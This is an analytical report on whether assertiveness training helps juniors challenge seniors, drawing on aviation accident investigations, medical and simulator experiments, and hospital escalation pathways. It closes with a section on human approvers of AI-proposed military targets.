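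To measure listening, the research assistants scored how others responded to each concern within the next three turns. Immediate action scored 2, agreement 1, no response 0 and disagreement −1. Noort and colleagues report that listening improved after CRM was introduced, but their printed statistics do not support this. They give F(1,133) = 1.685 with p < .001. The F statistic compares the variation a factor explains with the variation left over, and with these sample sizes an F of 1.685 corresponds to a p of about .20, which is not significant. The printed effect size, 0.191, would require an F of about 31.

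The F value may be a misprint and the conclusion correct. But the finding that crews listened less to juniors than to captains has the same fault, with a printed p of .002 where the F value gives about .25. Settling either point would require rerunning the analysis on the coded transcripts. Until then, the improvement in listening is unconfirmed, and so is the more reassuring explanation for the fall in voiced concerns. That explanation is also hard to reconcile with the study's finding that crews voiced fewer concerns where listening was poor. If better listening encourages people to speak, an improvement should have raised the share.

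Rank seems to have mattered even when the crew's own lives were at risk. The researchers scored the country where each airline was registered on power distance, the degree to which people accept inequality between ranks. Junior crew members were about 1.5 times less likely to voice a concern when the score was 50 points higher on a scale of roughly 100. The changes over time in speaking and listening appeared only where power distance was low. Because the score describes a whole country, it is a rough measure of what an individual first officer believed about captains.

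### First Air Flight 6560

On August 20, 2011, a First Air Boeing 737 with 15 people on board was approaching Resolute Bay in the Canadian Arctic in cloud. The captain was flying with the autopilot on. The compass reading was wrong by about 17 degrees, and the autopilot had probably stopped following the localizer, a radio beam aligned with the runway. The aircraft was drifting right, toward a hill, but the captain's display made it look as if it was turning back toward the beam. The first officer relied more on the localizer needle and the GPS, which both showed the drift.

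He first mentioned it 159 seconds before impact. The table lists his main remarks with the captain's responses and the nearest step of PACE. In the version the Transportation Safety Board of Canada describes, a challenge states the consequences of continuing and offers an alternative, and the emergency step is to take control.

| Seconds before impact | First officer | Captain | Nearest PACE step |
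|---|---|---|---|
| 159 to 142 | Says five times that the aircraft is off its track | Indicates that the autopilot is tracking properly | Alert |
| 105 | Asks the captain to confirm that the localizer needle is at full deflection, the end of its scale | Agrees, but asks why, since he thinks they are on the localizer | Probe |
| 101 to 95 | Says they are not on the localizer and mentions the hill to the right of the runway | Says that the autopilot has captured the localizer | Alert |
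| 82 | Suggests abandoning the approach and then solving the problem | Says he will continue | Half a challenge: an alternative, but no consequence |
| 70 | "We're 3 mile final; we're not configged" | Calls for the next flap setting | Alert |
| 63 | Says they need to go left | Says he can't | Half a challenge |
| 44 | Begins another suggestion | Interrupts to call for more flaps | Unfinished |
| 5 | Calls the captain by his first name and says, "I don't like this" | Does not reply before an alarm sounds | Alert |
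| 3 to 2 | "Go for it," then "Go around" | Calls for go-around thrust 0.6 seconds before impact | A command, without a reason |

Twelve people died, including both pilots.

This first officer would score high on a count of voiced concerns, but not on a measure of escalation. He began with firm statements, then went back to a question when the needle reached the end of its scale, a point at which Canadian guidance requires pilots to abandon the approach. He mentioned the hill and, 13 seconds later, suggested abandoning the approach, but he never said that they had to abandon it because they might hit the hill. As an example of what he could have said, the investigators gave "We are at risk of hitting the hill; we must go around."

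The first officer's remark that they were three miles out and not "configged" shows how a hint can backfire. Company policy required a go-around below 1,000 feet if the aircraft was too fast, off course or not yet configured for landing, and this one was all three. The investigators are almost certain that the first officer meant they should go around. The captain seems to have heard a reminder to finish setting up and called for more flaps, which gave the first officer more work. In the final minutes the first officer was moving the flaps, talking to the control tower, checking the landing gear and trying to change the captain's mind. He missed five required callouts, and the investigators conclude that he had too little attention left to work out a better way to persuade the captain.

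The captain answered most of the first officer's objections and does not appear to have been ignoring him out of arrogance. For well over a minute, the pilots discussed little except where the aircraft was. The captain was trying to work out how to land, while the first officer was trying to get him to stop. The captain's instruments supported his view, and the first officer kept giving him readings without saying what they meant for the flight.

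### Why the first officer did not take control

First Air's two-communication rule had a strict takeover clause, but a captain could satisfy the rule with any reply. This captain kept replying, so the rule never clearly applied. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada concluded that stress and workload had subtly incapacitated him, and that the first officer probably did not recognize this. Few people would recognize incapacitation in a captain who was still talking and moving the controls. The ICAO wording, which requires an appropriate response, would have worked better here because the captain's answers did nothing to correct the drift.

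The company had no other procedure for moving from advice to control. Its manual did not include a go-around call for the monitoring pilot. Investigators interviewed nine of the airline's 737 pilots. All nine knew that a full deflection required a go-around, but they agreed that a first officer could not command one. They expected a first officer to suggest or negotiate one instead. When asked how they would start a go-around from the monitoring seat if an approach became unstable, some took up to 90 seconds to answer. The first officer of Flight 6560 had about 79 seconds left when the captain rejected his suggestion. One of the nine interviewed pilots, however, said he would take control as a last resort.

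First Air's introductory CRM course omitted five of the eight required subjects, including the module on attitudes and behavior, which covered assertive statements and had a single slide on PACE. Transport Canada, the regulator, had designed a two-day course. First Air taught its version in 4.5 hours, including lunch and breaks, which left little more than three hours for instruction. The investigators watched this course in April 2012, after the accident, and judged it likely that both pilots had taken a similar one. The first officer's records show that he covered three other subjects on the same day as his introductory course in 2007. His last refresher was only five months before the crash.

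Sorting accidents by whether the crew had CRM training can be misleading. Both pilots in this accident were up to date according to their records, but they may never have practiced a challenge. If the accident counts as a failure of training, the training that failed was a short course with most of the relevant material removed.

Status explains the first officer's behavior more convincingly than timidity does. He had been a captain on a smaller aircraft with the same airline for almost two years before he moved to the 737 that June as a first officer. In the junior role he made suggestions instead of giving orders, as the status explanation predicts. He had 103 hours on the 737, while the captain had 5,200, and his inexperience with the aircraft may also have made him doubt his own reading of the problem. At one point he asked the captain whether they had done something wrong.

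The investigators believe the first officer probably felt inhibited from taking over because no policy clearly allowed it. They could not interview him, but this inference fits what his colleagues said. In November 2011 First Air announced that any crew member could command a go-around by saying "Go around," and it later extended the introductory course to a full day. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada does not report whether first officers then used this authority.

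### First officers who had the words or the authority

Other cases suggest that better wording or a better rule would not always have been enough. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada cites three in which the first officer did not take control:

- At Mangalore, India, in 2010, a first officer told the captain three times to go around. The captain landed anyway and ran off the end of the runway, and 158 people died. Investigators there blamed, among other things, ambiguous instructions about the first officer's power to act.
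- At Yogyakarta, Indonesia, in 2007, a captain repeatedly ignored warnings to go around and overran the runway, killing 21. Company instructions told the first officer to take control, but he did not.
- Off the Canadian coast in July 2011, a helicopter captain who was possibly disoriented let the aircraft sink toward the sea. The operator's two-challenge rule required the first officer to take over. He did not, and the descent ended 38 feet above the water.

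The first officer at Mangalore had the right words and the other two had written authority to take control, both of which First Air's first officer lacked, but none of the three took control. Investigators look into events that go wrong, so these cases are all failures. A first officer who took control at 500 feet and flew a safe go-around might not appear in any report. The cases therefore show that a takeover clause can fail, but not how often it does.

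The 2009 crash that led the NTSB to call for assertiveness exercises involved an Empire Airlines cargo aircraft whose flaps malfunctioned as it approached Lubbock, Texas, in icing conditions. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the first officer was already flying, so she could have gone around without taking control from the captain. She asked him whether she should, and he dismissed the idea. He took the controls at 700 feet, and she said nothing more about going around. Both pilots survived, so investigators could ask her why she hadn't pressed the point.

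She told them she had wanted to go around and put it as a question to avoid "stepping on toes." She had trusted that the captain had a good reason to continue. After he took over, she was still concerned and felt she should have called for a go-around again, but she did not know why she hadn't. The captain had 13,935 flight hours to her 2,109, and colleagues called him a "guru." Other captains said she did not seem to have trouble standing up for something in the cockpit.

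By her account, the captain's experience made her less sure that he was wrong and less willing to say so again. PACE would have given her a next step after her question was dismissed, but it could not have helped her judge whether he was right.

Her CRM training had included no role-play. The NTSB argued that practice helps pilots act on what they know about assertiveness, and that lectures provide no targeted practice or feedback. The experiment by Smith-Jentsch and her coauthors is consistent with this argument. It supports the recommendation better than the crash does, because one accident involving a pilot who had no role-play cannot show that role-play would have prevented it.

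In an earlier case, in 1996, a Continental Airlines captain in Houston rejected his first officer's request to go around, and the first officer did not contest the decision. The NTSB then asked the FAA to require airlines to assure pilots that appropriate questioning would bring no reprisals, and to have pilots practice stating concerns clearly. The FAA put the assurance about reprisals into an advisory circular but did not issue a bulletin, and the NTSB classed its response as unacceptable. Thirteen years after the circular, the NTSB wrote that it was still investigating accidents in which one pilot failed to question the other.

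### Accidents by which pilot was flying

Single accidents cannot show how common such failures are. In 1994 the NTSB reviewed all 37 major US airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 that involved the crew's actions. In 31 of them, according to *Effects of flight crew role assignment on aviation accidents and incidents* (Becker and Ayton, 2024), a crew member failed to monitor or challenge another's error. This category includes both first officers who never noticed a problem and those who noticed but kept quiet, and assertiveness training is useful only to the second group. The board also had no comparable figure for safe flights, on which crews presumably miss errors too.

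The captain was flying in 30 of the 37 accidents. Captains and first officers usually take turns at the controls, so one would expect the captain to be flying in about half. If either pilot were equally likely to be flying in each accident, the captain would be flying in 30 or more of them about once in 10,000 times. The NTSB said it could not draw any conclusion from this.

A captain's errors may be more dangerous because first officers are less willing to correct them. Becker and Ayton tested whether the pattern had survived the spread of CRM. They examined 841 accidents and serious incidents worldwide from 2000 to 2020, in which 5,318 people died. Significantly more of these events, and more of the deaths, occurred with the captain flying, and the captain's share of events rose over the period. In 72 percent of cases there was no emergency or technical fault. They judged that the crew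 could have prevented 88 percent of the events.

They conclude that measures such as CRM training "fail to prevent ineffective flight crew teamwork." That the pattern persists suggests that training has not removed the effect of rank, but the study doesn't show that training has no effect, because it has no comparison group of crews without CRM. Accidents could have become much rarer under both captains and first officers while the imbalance between them remained.

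The imbalance also has causes other than silence. A 2018 review of 18 studies that Becker and Ayton summarize gives three: a captain who is flying has less attention left for command, a first officer has less experience to use in monitoring, and a first officer's lower status makes it harder to object. Only the last concerns assertiveness. A captain may also take the controls because a flight is already going badly, as happened at Lubbock. A study that records who was flying at the time of the crash would count that accident against the captain, although the trouble began while the first officer was flying.

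A simulator experiment by Behrend and Dehais, described in the same summary, removes some of these complications. They gave 62 airline pilots a landing in which the tailwind required a go-around. Rank made no significant difference to the decision when the pilot under test was flying, but when that pilot was monitoring, significantly more captains than first officers initiated a go-around. First officers could evidently make the decision when flying, but were less ready to impose it on the other pilot. This is close to the behavior that graded assertiveness training is meant to change, although the experiment did not test any training.

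### What airline pilots say about keeping quiet

Surveys can identify concerns that pilots kept to themselves, about which cockpit recordings and accident counts reveal little. In an older survey of 249 British airline pilots, which the NTSB cited after the Lubbock crash, nearly 40 percent of first officers said they had more than once failed to tell a captain about a safety concern. Their reasons included avoiding conflict and deferring to the captain's experience, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. This does not conflict with the finding that crews spoke up before almost every accident, because a pilot can voice many concerns and still withhold a few important ones.

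Perkins (2024), in *Optimizing Risk Mitigation with Advanced Interpersonal Skills Training*, studied this self-silencing with data from 1,600 experienced pilots at a large US airline. She surveyed pilots over time around a lecture-based course on bias, psychological safety, communication and resilience, and interviewed some of them. After the course, pilots endorsed interpersonal skills more strongly, and the effect was strongest among women and non-white men. She also built a model of how certain behavior by captains makes first officers less willing to speak. Some first officers respond to such captains by doing the bare minimum.

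Perkins concludes that the training improves safety by reducing self-silencing. However, the survey found a change in attitude, and pilots who value communication more may still say nothing to a captain who has just snapped at them. The interviews are more useful to a course designer because they identify how captains silence people, which a script for juniors does not change.

### Looking for fewer accidents and less harm

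None of these studies links graded assertiveness training to fewer accidents, and none of the trials or reviews of hospital training links it to less patient harm. Noort and colleagues write that efforts to increase speaking up have wide support but "little real-world evidence from accidents." A connection is plausible, since first officers in several of these crashes saw the danger in time. But the training became popular because it seemed plausible, before anyone had tested it.

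Airlines can look for an effect in routine flights without waiting for crashes. Flight recorders can detect unstable approaches, in which the aircraft is too fast, too high, off course or not ready to land. Such an approach normally requires a go-around, but figures quoted by the Transportation Safety Board of Canada suggest that 3.5 to 4 percent of approaches are unstable and that crews break off only about 3 percent of these. In each of the others, the monitoring pilot could have called for a go-around but either did not or failed to get one.

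Suppose training doubled the share of unstable approaches that crews break off, from 3 to 6 percent. An airline would need about 750 unstable approaches by trained crews and 750 by untrained crews to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. It would take about 20,000 flights in each group to yield that many, or somewhat more because the same pilots would appear repeatedly. A medium-sized airline could collect this data in months. It could train crews at some randomly chosen bases a year before the others, so that changes in weather or company policy would affect both groups alike.

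The flight data would show what the crew did but not who prompted it. If captains attended the same course, they might break off more approaches unprompted while first officers stayed as quiet as before. The airline would therefore need to interview both pilots, separately and in confidence, soon after each unstable approach to ask who first said "go around" and what the other answered.

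## Changing the senior's response and the junior's authority

The first officers at Resolute Bay and Mangalore spoke up, and their captains carried on. Better training might have made the first officers' challenges clearer, but it would not have changed how the captains treated them, what their companies allowed them to do next, or the consequences they would have faced for a go-around that proved unnecessary. Several experiments have tested the effect of a senior's conduct. The evidence on formal authority and protection from reprisal is thinner and comes mainly from company rules, surveys and interviews.

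### A surgeon who invites questions or forbids them

In *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up*, Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 55 medical students to assist the same surgeon, who encouraged some of them to speak up and discouraged the others. The students first learned on a keyhole surgery simulator to burn tissue before cutting it. They then assisted at a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube. With 28 students, the surgeon followed an encouraging script, with lines such as "Your opinion is important." He told the other 27, "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." Later he instructed every student to cut without burning.

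The researchers counted students as speaking up only if they questioned the instruction and did not cut. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students (82 percent) spoke up, compared with 8 of 27 (30 percent) in the discouraged group. The difference is 52 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 22 points. The groups were similar in personality, sex and level of training, so the surgeon's words probably caused the difference.

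A student's refusal to cut is a demanding measure because it prevented the error whether or not the surgeon agreed. But the student only had to do nothing, which is easier than taking the controls from a captain.

The experiment had no comparison group in which the surgeon neither encouraged nor discouraged questions. If 75 percent of students would have spoken up to a surgeon who never mentioned questions, the discouraging script caused most of the difference between the groups, and a hospital should concentrate on stopping surgeons from silencing people. If only 35 percent would have, most of the difference came from the invitation to ask questions. Barzallo Salazar and colleagues conclude only that a discouraging environment makes trainees speak up less often.

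Friedman, Hayter and Everett (2015), in *Power and conflict*, found a much smaller difference among doctors training in anesthesia. A confederate playing the consultant made clearly wrong decisions during a simulated airway emergency, giving each of 34 trainees four chances to object. The consultant was strict and distant with some trainees and open and inclusive with the others. The median best score for how well trainees challenged the decisions was 3.5 with the open consultant and 3.0 with the strict one, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.06). A study this small could have missed a modest effect, but the trainees challenged poorly even when the consultant was open.

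The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the results. Barzallo Salazar's discouraging surgeon told students not to ask questions, so their silence was partly obedience, whereas Friedman's strict consultant differed mainly in manner. The students also had to remember one rule they had just learned, while the doctors had to manage an emergency. An airline that wants captains to encourage challenges should therefore give them something explicit to say, because asking them to be friendlier may achieve little.

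### A captain who prefers to land

A senior can also influence juniors without telling them whether they may speak up. In *Hierarchy in the cockpit*, 17 male student pilots looked at 50 landing situations at four levels of risk and decided alone whether to land or go around. A uniformed Air France captain who flew the Airbus A380 then came in, shook hands and told an invented story about landing successfully in bad conditions. After he left, the students judged the same situations again. This time each student made a private choice, learned the captain's choice, and made a final choice that he would see. The captain chose to land in all but the extremely risky situations.

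Alone, the students chose to land in 57 percent of the moderately risky situations and 34 percent of the highly risky ones, according to *How does the cockpit pecking order impact decision-making during the final approach*, an article in The Conversation by one of the researchers. With the captain, these rates rose "by 19% and 15%," to 76 and 49 percent if the increases are in percentage points, or to about 68 and 39 percent if they are relative.

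In moderately risky situations, the students chose to land more often even before they knew the captain's choice, perhaps because they wanted to look competent. In highly risky situations, they did so only after learning that he would land. A script could help only in highly risky situations, where a student who has privately decided to go around still has an objection to voice.

Every student judged the situations alone first and with the captain afterward, so some of the rise at moderate risk could come from seeing the same displays twice. Repetition is a poor explanation for the change at high risk, because that change came between the private and final choices.

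A student who gives way to an experienced captain may simply be learning from him. The researchers argue against this explanation because students who rated the captain as more authoritative gave way more, while their ratings of his trustworthiness made no detectable difference. With only 17 people, however, the study could have missed even a fairly strong link with trust. It also paired near-beginners with a captain of very high status, so its effects are probably larger than those in an ordinary crew.

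A cautious captain made the students' decisions safer. In *Hierarchical Pressure In The Cockpit* (Fabre, Matton and colleagues, 2020), students deciding alone chose to land in 30 percent of the most dangerous situations, which the paper describes as ones where landing would inevitably cause an accident. After learning that the captain wanted to go around, they still chose to land in 8 percent. Training captains to make better decisions would therefore also improve some first officers' decisions, without either having to challenge the other.

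### Encouragement before the danger is close

Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *The sounds of safety silence*, tested encouragement with people who had no rank to defend. They told 404 participants, mostly students, that the study was about creativity. Each participant built a footbridge from two chairs and a plank that supposedly held only 30 kilograms. A research assistant then announced a plan to walk across it. Of the 392 participants whose results the researchers could use, 309 said afterward that the footbridge idea had concerned them, but only half of these had spoken up before the assistant finished crossing.

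The experiment varied three things before the footbridge appeared:

- Visible hazards: participants described what was hazardous about a photograph of a man crossing a busy street while on the phone, or what was typical about it.
- Clear responsibility: they wrote about a time when they had been responsible for an outcome, or when it had been unclear who was.
- Encouragement: the assistant either invited them to share their opinions or told them to keep quiet and warned that speaking might reduce their payment.

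Only encouragement had a direct effect on how much concerned participants said about safety. Those who were encouraged used four more words from a list associated with safety concerns, an increase of about a quarter of a standard deviation. But the list includes common words such as "but," "just" and "you," and participants' scores on it had a 0.95 correlation with the total number of words they spoke. Encouraged participants also talked more overall, which may largely explain the increase.

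The timing of the first warning is more useful evidence because it depends on when people spoke up, not how many words they used. Encouragement made people less likely to stay silent at the first stage, when the assistant introduced the idea. Many people wait if they have no reason to speak early. Of the 187 participants who spoke up, 104 did so only after the assistant had announced the walk. In a cockpit, a similar delay would use up altitude. A captain could apply this finding by saying before the descent, "If we're low and I don't correct it, call a go-around."

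Noort and colleagues also report that clear responsibility made people more likely to speak up at the second stage, when they placed the plank across the chairs. However, their printed odds ratio, 0.257, would mean it made them less likely to. The exercise failed to make participants feel more responsible, so it was a poor test of responsibility. The photograph made people more concerned about the plank, but it did not increase safety talk overall, and Noort and colleagues report no stage at which it did. Among participants who had looked for hazards in it, those who were more concerned asked more questions.

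As in the surgical experiment, the comparison was with active discouragement. In that condition, the assistant threatened part of a £5 reward, so the benefit may have come from leaving out the threat. That would still be useful to know, since organizations can probably stop seniors from threatening people more easily than they can make them inspiring.

### What counts as listening

The senior's response to a challenge matters, as does the encouragement that comes before it. In the accident study by Noort, Reader and Gillespie, disagreeing with a challenge scored lower for listening than not responding, so every refusal counted as bad listening, even when the junior was wrong.

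Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool*, classify responses by whether the listener engages with the concern. Their tool has six categories:

| Response | What the listener does | Engages with the concern? |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing | Agrees and acts | Yes |
| Declining | Understands the concern but disagrees or cannot act on it | Yes |
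| Questioning | Asks for repetition or more information | Yes |
| Elaborating | Adds information about the problem or the next step | Yes |
| Dismissing | Ignores, silences or belittles the speaker, or replies with something irrelevant | No |
| Token listening | Agrees in words but does not act accordingly | No |

A trainer who scored only spoken replies would rate the wrong crew higher in these two cases. When birds disabled US Airways Flight 1549 in 2009, a controller offered the captain a runway. He answered, "We're unable," and landed safely in the Hudson River. The new tool counts his refusal as listening. In 1962, the crew of a South African airliner repeated an instruction to descend but did not descend, and collided with another aircraft.

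The tool is least reliable for declining, dismissing and token listening, the categories a designer of assertiveness training most needs. Three raters applied it to 110 transcripts. Their overall agreement was good, at 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, but it was only between 0.19 and 0.24 for these three categories. One rater found two cases of declining, while the others found 51 and 72. All three categories were rare, so the raters had little practice with them.

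First Air Flight 6560 also shows that engaging with a concern doesn't guarantee safety. The captain answered the first officer's warnings and gave his reasons, which looks more like declining the warnings than dismissing them, but he was wrong. A course for captains should therefore teach them to check a concern against a second source before rejecting it.

Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, studied how listening affects what happens next by comparing transcripts of 45 incidents, of which 15 involved deaths, 15 involved damage but no deaths, and 15 involved neither. They propose that engaging with a concern helps a team reach an accurate, shared understanding of the danger in time to avoid harm. Pandolfo (2025) tested this idea on 412 incidents in a doctoral thesis, *Safety listening*. Listening helped teams recover their understanding after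 it had broken down, and better understanding was associated with less severe outcomes.

These studies include near misses, so unlike the accident transcripts, they can show challenges that worked. In 2017, for example, Air China Flight 428 turned toward mountains after leaving Hong Kong. The controller ordered a right turn and a faster climb, received an unclear reply, and repeated the climb order more urgently. The crew complied. But first officers often lack a controller's authority to give such orders, so these results may not apply to a junior challenging a captain.

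The severity of the emergency could also explain both whether a crew asks questions and whether it survives. A crew with a minor fault and plenty of height has time to ask questions and will probably survive whether it asks them or not, while a crew that has lost both engines may not have time to ask. To show that listening itself reduces harm, researchers would have to train some seniors to listen and compare their crews with others facing the same emergency.

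Seniors can practice in a simulator, as juniors do. In *Maybe I'm not that approachable*, obstetricians acted as confederates in 13 simulations with a total of 39 colleagues, making five planned errors of judgment or professional conduct in each. Twelve faculty members then discussed what team leaders do to encourage or discourage challenges. The researchers criticize simulation studies for focusing almost entirely on making subordinates more courageous. Playing a senior who is wrong could show doctors how hard they are to contradict, but the study did not test whether the obstetricians behaved differently afterward.

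### A duty to speak and the power to stop

American Airlines' rule that first officers must always offer advice made challenging the captain a duty, without training anyone. Under the rule, a first officer who kept quiet about a danger was breaking company procedure. This addresses part of the problem that the status explanation identifies, because a first officer who is doing a duty does not have to claim to know better than the captain.

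Besco wrote in 1990 that the paragraph had been in American's flight procedures for more than 25 years, well before assertiveness became fashionable. He believed that without this kind of company support, copilots would stop offering advice. This was an experienced captain's judgment, and he gave no figures comparing American's first officers with those at other airlines.

Unlike American's rule, a go-around policy can give a junior pilot the power to stop a landing. According to The Conversation, a crew must go around if either pilot calls for it, regardless of rank, but studies have found that first officers make the call less often than captains. Differences in experience may explain some of the gap, but the gap also suggests, like the cases at Yogyakarta and off the Canadian coast, that formal authority does not remove the effect of rank.

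A hospital can instead let the junior take the dispute to someone else. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* (Sur, Besa and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at a 691-bed hospital in the northeastern United States. A cardiologist prescribed dofetilide, a heart-rhythm drug, to a patient whose electrocardiogram showed that it was unsafe. Nurses and pharmacists objected emphatically, but the cardiologist insisted, and the patient developed a life-threatening rhythm disturbance. The staff had stated the error clearly, so more practice with CUS phrases would have added little.

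Reviewers blamed the lack of a precise way to escalate in real time. The hospital then drew up a list of phone numbers for staff to call in order. The list let a nurse reach someone who could overrule the prescriber, though it did not let the nurse veto a prescription. All the department heads supported the list, and every nursing unit received training.

A survey that began about a year later suggests that many staff had needed such a list. Of 128 respondents, 89 had at some point feared that a doctor or other provider would harm a patient, and 48 of them had hesitated because they did not know whom to contact beyond the provider and their own supervisor. About a quarter of respondents had used the pathway, and 79 percent expected to use it if they had such a concern. But 47 percent were unsure how to use it, and more than a third had never heard of it. The copies posted at nursing stations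 had no phone numbers.

The survey was voluntary, and only about 9 percent of some 1,400 eligible staff answered. People who had used the pathway may have been more willing to reply. The 34 users are about a quarter of the respondents but only 2.4 percent of all eligible staff, so the true rate of use could be far lower than a quarter. The researchers also did not record actual calls or what happened after them.

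Sur and colleagues conclude that communication training alone is not enough. Their survey did not compare the pathway with training, so they base this conclusion on earlier reviews that found no consistent benefit from such training. The case of the cardiologist supports a narrower conclusion, that when a senior has heard a clear objection and refuses to act, the junior needs somewhere else to take it.

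### What happens to the junior afterward

A junior who expects punishment may stay silent despite having the right words and the authority to use them. American's rule protected first officers from official reprisal, but not from unofficial retaliation, such as a captain being hostile during a trip or criticizing them to other captains. Copilots at one major airline had a joke code of conduct, reprinted by Besco, that told them to "speak very, very softly" to the captain. New first officers learn what is safe to say from both their colleagues and the manual.

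*'If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up'* (Guraya, Ennab and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 health professionals in Dubai and identifies eight ways they talked about speaking up. Most of these treated it as a matter of conscience, loyalty or professional duty. Only one treated it as a threat to professional survival, and it was most prominent among residents, who depend on seniors for supervision and evaluation. The participants were volunteers, so the study cannot show how common this fear is, but it suggests that protection matters most to the people assertiveness courses are usually meant to help.

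Two respondents in the hospital survey commented on retaliation or how concerns were handled. One always worried about retaliation but wrote that the provider in the most recent incident had not retaliated, "which makes me trust this provider more." This is a single comment, but it suggests that staff judge a promise of protection by how earlier disputes ended.

A useful protection rule would cover both the challenge and what happens to the first officer afterward. It should protect a first officer who calls for a go-around in good faith and turns out to be wrong, because people often have to act before they can be sure. It should also cover first officers who use a takeover clause. An airline could check whether the rule works by comparing the later evaluations and assignments of first officers who challenged captains with those of similar colleagues who had not. This would detect official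 penalties but not informal ones, such as a captain's coldness.

### How the effects compare with those of training

| What changed | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's instructions (Barzallo Salazar and colleagues) | Inviting opinions against forbidding questions | 82 against 30 percent questioned the order and did not cut |
| Consultant's manner (Friedman and colleagues, 2015) | Open against strict | Median best challenge 3.5 against 3.0, not significant |
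| Assistant's instructions (Noort and colleagues) | Encouraging against discouraging | About a quarter of a standard deviation more safety-related words |
| Training (Da Silva and colleagues) | Interactive video against paper case | 82 against 39 percent used the two-challenge rule correctly |
| Training (Raemer and colleagues) | Workshop before the test against workshop after it | No significant difference |
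| Training (Chen and colleagues) | Trained against control groups, pooled | 0.58 standard deviations higher |

The surgeon's words had a larger effect than the interactive video (52 points against 43), but this does not show that changing seniors works better. Barzallo Salazar's comparison group had a surgeon who told them not to ask questions, while Da Silva's had only a less engaging lesson. Any intervention will look stronger when compared with a group that someone is actively discouraging. The studies also measured different outcomes, since Barzallo Salazar looked at refusing to make a cut and Da Silva at phrasing an objection in the taught form. Nor can a quarter of a standard deviation in word use be compared with Chen's 0.58, because talking more is not the same as challenging.

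Friedman's two studies allow a fairer comparison because both put anesthesia trainees in simulated emergencies with a supervisor who made wrong decisions. In the first, the supervisor's manner made no significant difference. In the second, *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017), residents who had learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor did better than residents with only general teamwork training. These results favor training, although changing a supervisor's manner is a milder intervention than having the supervisor directly invite objections.

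Training and better conduct by seniors should also make each other more effective, because they act on different links between noticing an error and correcting it. In the earlier hypothetical example, the chain succeeded 16 percent of the time, and training that raised clear speech from 50 to 90 percent increased this to 29 percent. Suppose better conduct raises each of three other links (deciding to speak, being heard and changing the action) from 80 to 90 percent. Success then rises to 23 percent without training and 42 percent with it. Training therefore adds 19 percentage points when seniors behave better, compared with 13 when they do not.

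An experiment could test this by randomly assigning juniors to training or no training, and to a neutral or an encouraging senior. About 200 juniors would be enough to detect a rise in challenges from 40 to 60 percent due to either the training or the encouraging senior. Testing whether the two strengthen each other would take about four times as many juniors, even if that effect were equally large.

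### The case for training juniors first

A junior with authority still needs to practice what to say. The First Air pilots who struggled to explain how they would start a go-around would not have become fluent just because the company changed its manual. Friedman's trainees struggled to challenge even an open and inclusive consultant. Of the 28 students whom Barzallo Salazar's surgeon had encouraged, 23 questioned the order and refused to cut, but the other five did not do both.

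Training also stays with first officers as they fly with many different captains. The captains who most discourage challenges may be the last to benefit from a course on listening. An airline can train its new first officers within weeks, but changing how every captain behaves may take years.

Training may lead juniors to challenge seniors who will punish them for it. This risk is a good reason to put the duty to speak up and protection from reprisal in writing before the first class, which takes a few paragraphs in a manual and a manager willing to enforce them. The risk is a weaker reason to postpone training until every captain listens well, because juniors most need practiced words with captains who don't listen.

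## Whether training could make approvers veto automated force

An approver is a person who must consent before a machine-proposed use of force goes ahead, so withholding consent should be enough to stop it. This seems a stronger position than that of a first officer, who must persuade a captain he disagrees with or take the controls. Whether assertiveness training would lead more approvers to refuse depends on what they can see, how long they have to look and whether their refusal stops the action.

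### What an approver sees and decides

The best-documented current example is the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that US forces used in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes computer-vision models that scan drone and satellite video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Within the same program, a user picks a target, compares the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches the result. The software can also rank the weapons. Human analysts are responsible for checking the AI's labels.

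The screen may not show why the AI picked a target. GZERO Media (2026) relays an account from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven. An army artillery targeter was skeptical of the system at first, but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why it had flagged each target. Human approval is supposed to prevent this behavior, though the account is one soldier's experience at second hand.

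Approval can also be a person's last action before the weapon fires. The company behind Maven's software says parts of the process can run automatically, so that once an operator approves a target, the system connects the sensor to the weapon (Rozouvan, 2026, *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*). In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targets by phone or tablet.

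It is hard to say how long approvers have for each target. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a House subcommittee that Maven and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets and shorten targeting "from days into seconds." Stanley later said that the time needed to synchronize targeting had fallen "from weeks to hours." Both figures describe a process with many steps, not the time a person spends on one target.

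Manson puts Maven's capacity at about 5,000 targets a day since the addition of large language models, or one every 17 seconds. As a rough estimate, ten reviewers working at a time and dividing the targets equally would each have just under three minutes per target. The real number of reviewers is not public, and Maven may not run at full capacity. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that generated targets in Gaza, are another reason for caution. They said operators had only seconds for each decision, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, consider probably incorrect.

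US rules do not clearly give the approver a veto. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It also requires training and a display that trained operators can readily understand. But its statement of policy does not require commanders to respect an operator's refusal. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover software that only recommends targets.

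The military maintains that commanders always make the final decision. If so, a targeter who clicks "accept" is passing a proposal up the chain, and a commander who disagrees with a rejection can presumably ask someone else to look again. A veto would stop the action, but many low-ranking approvers may only be able to advise, much like a first officer.

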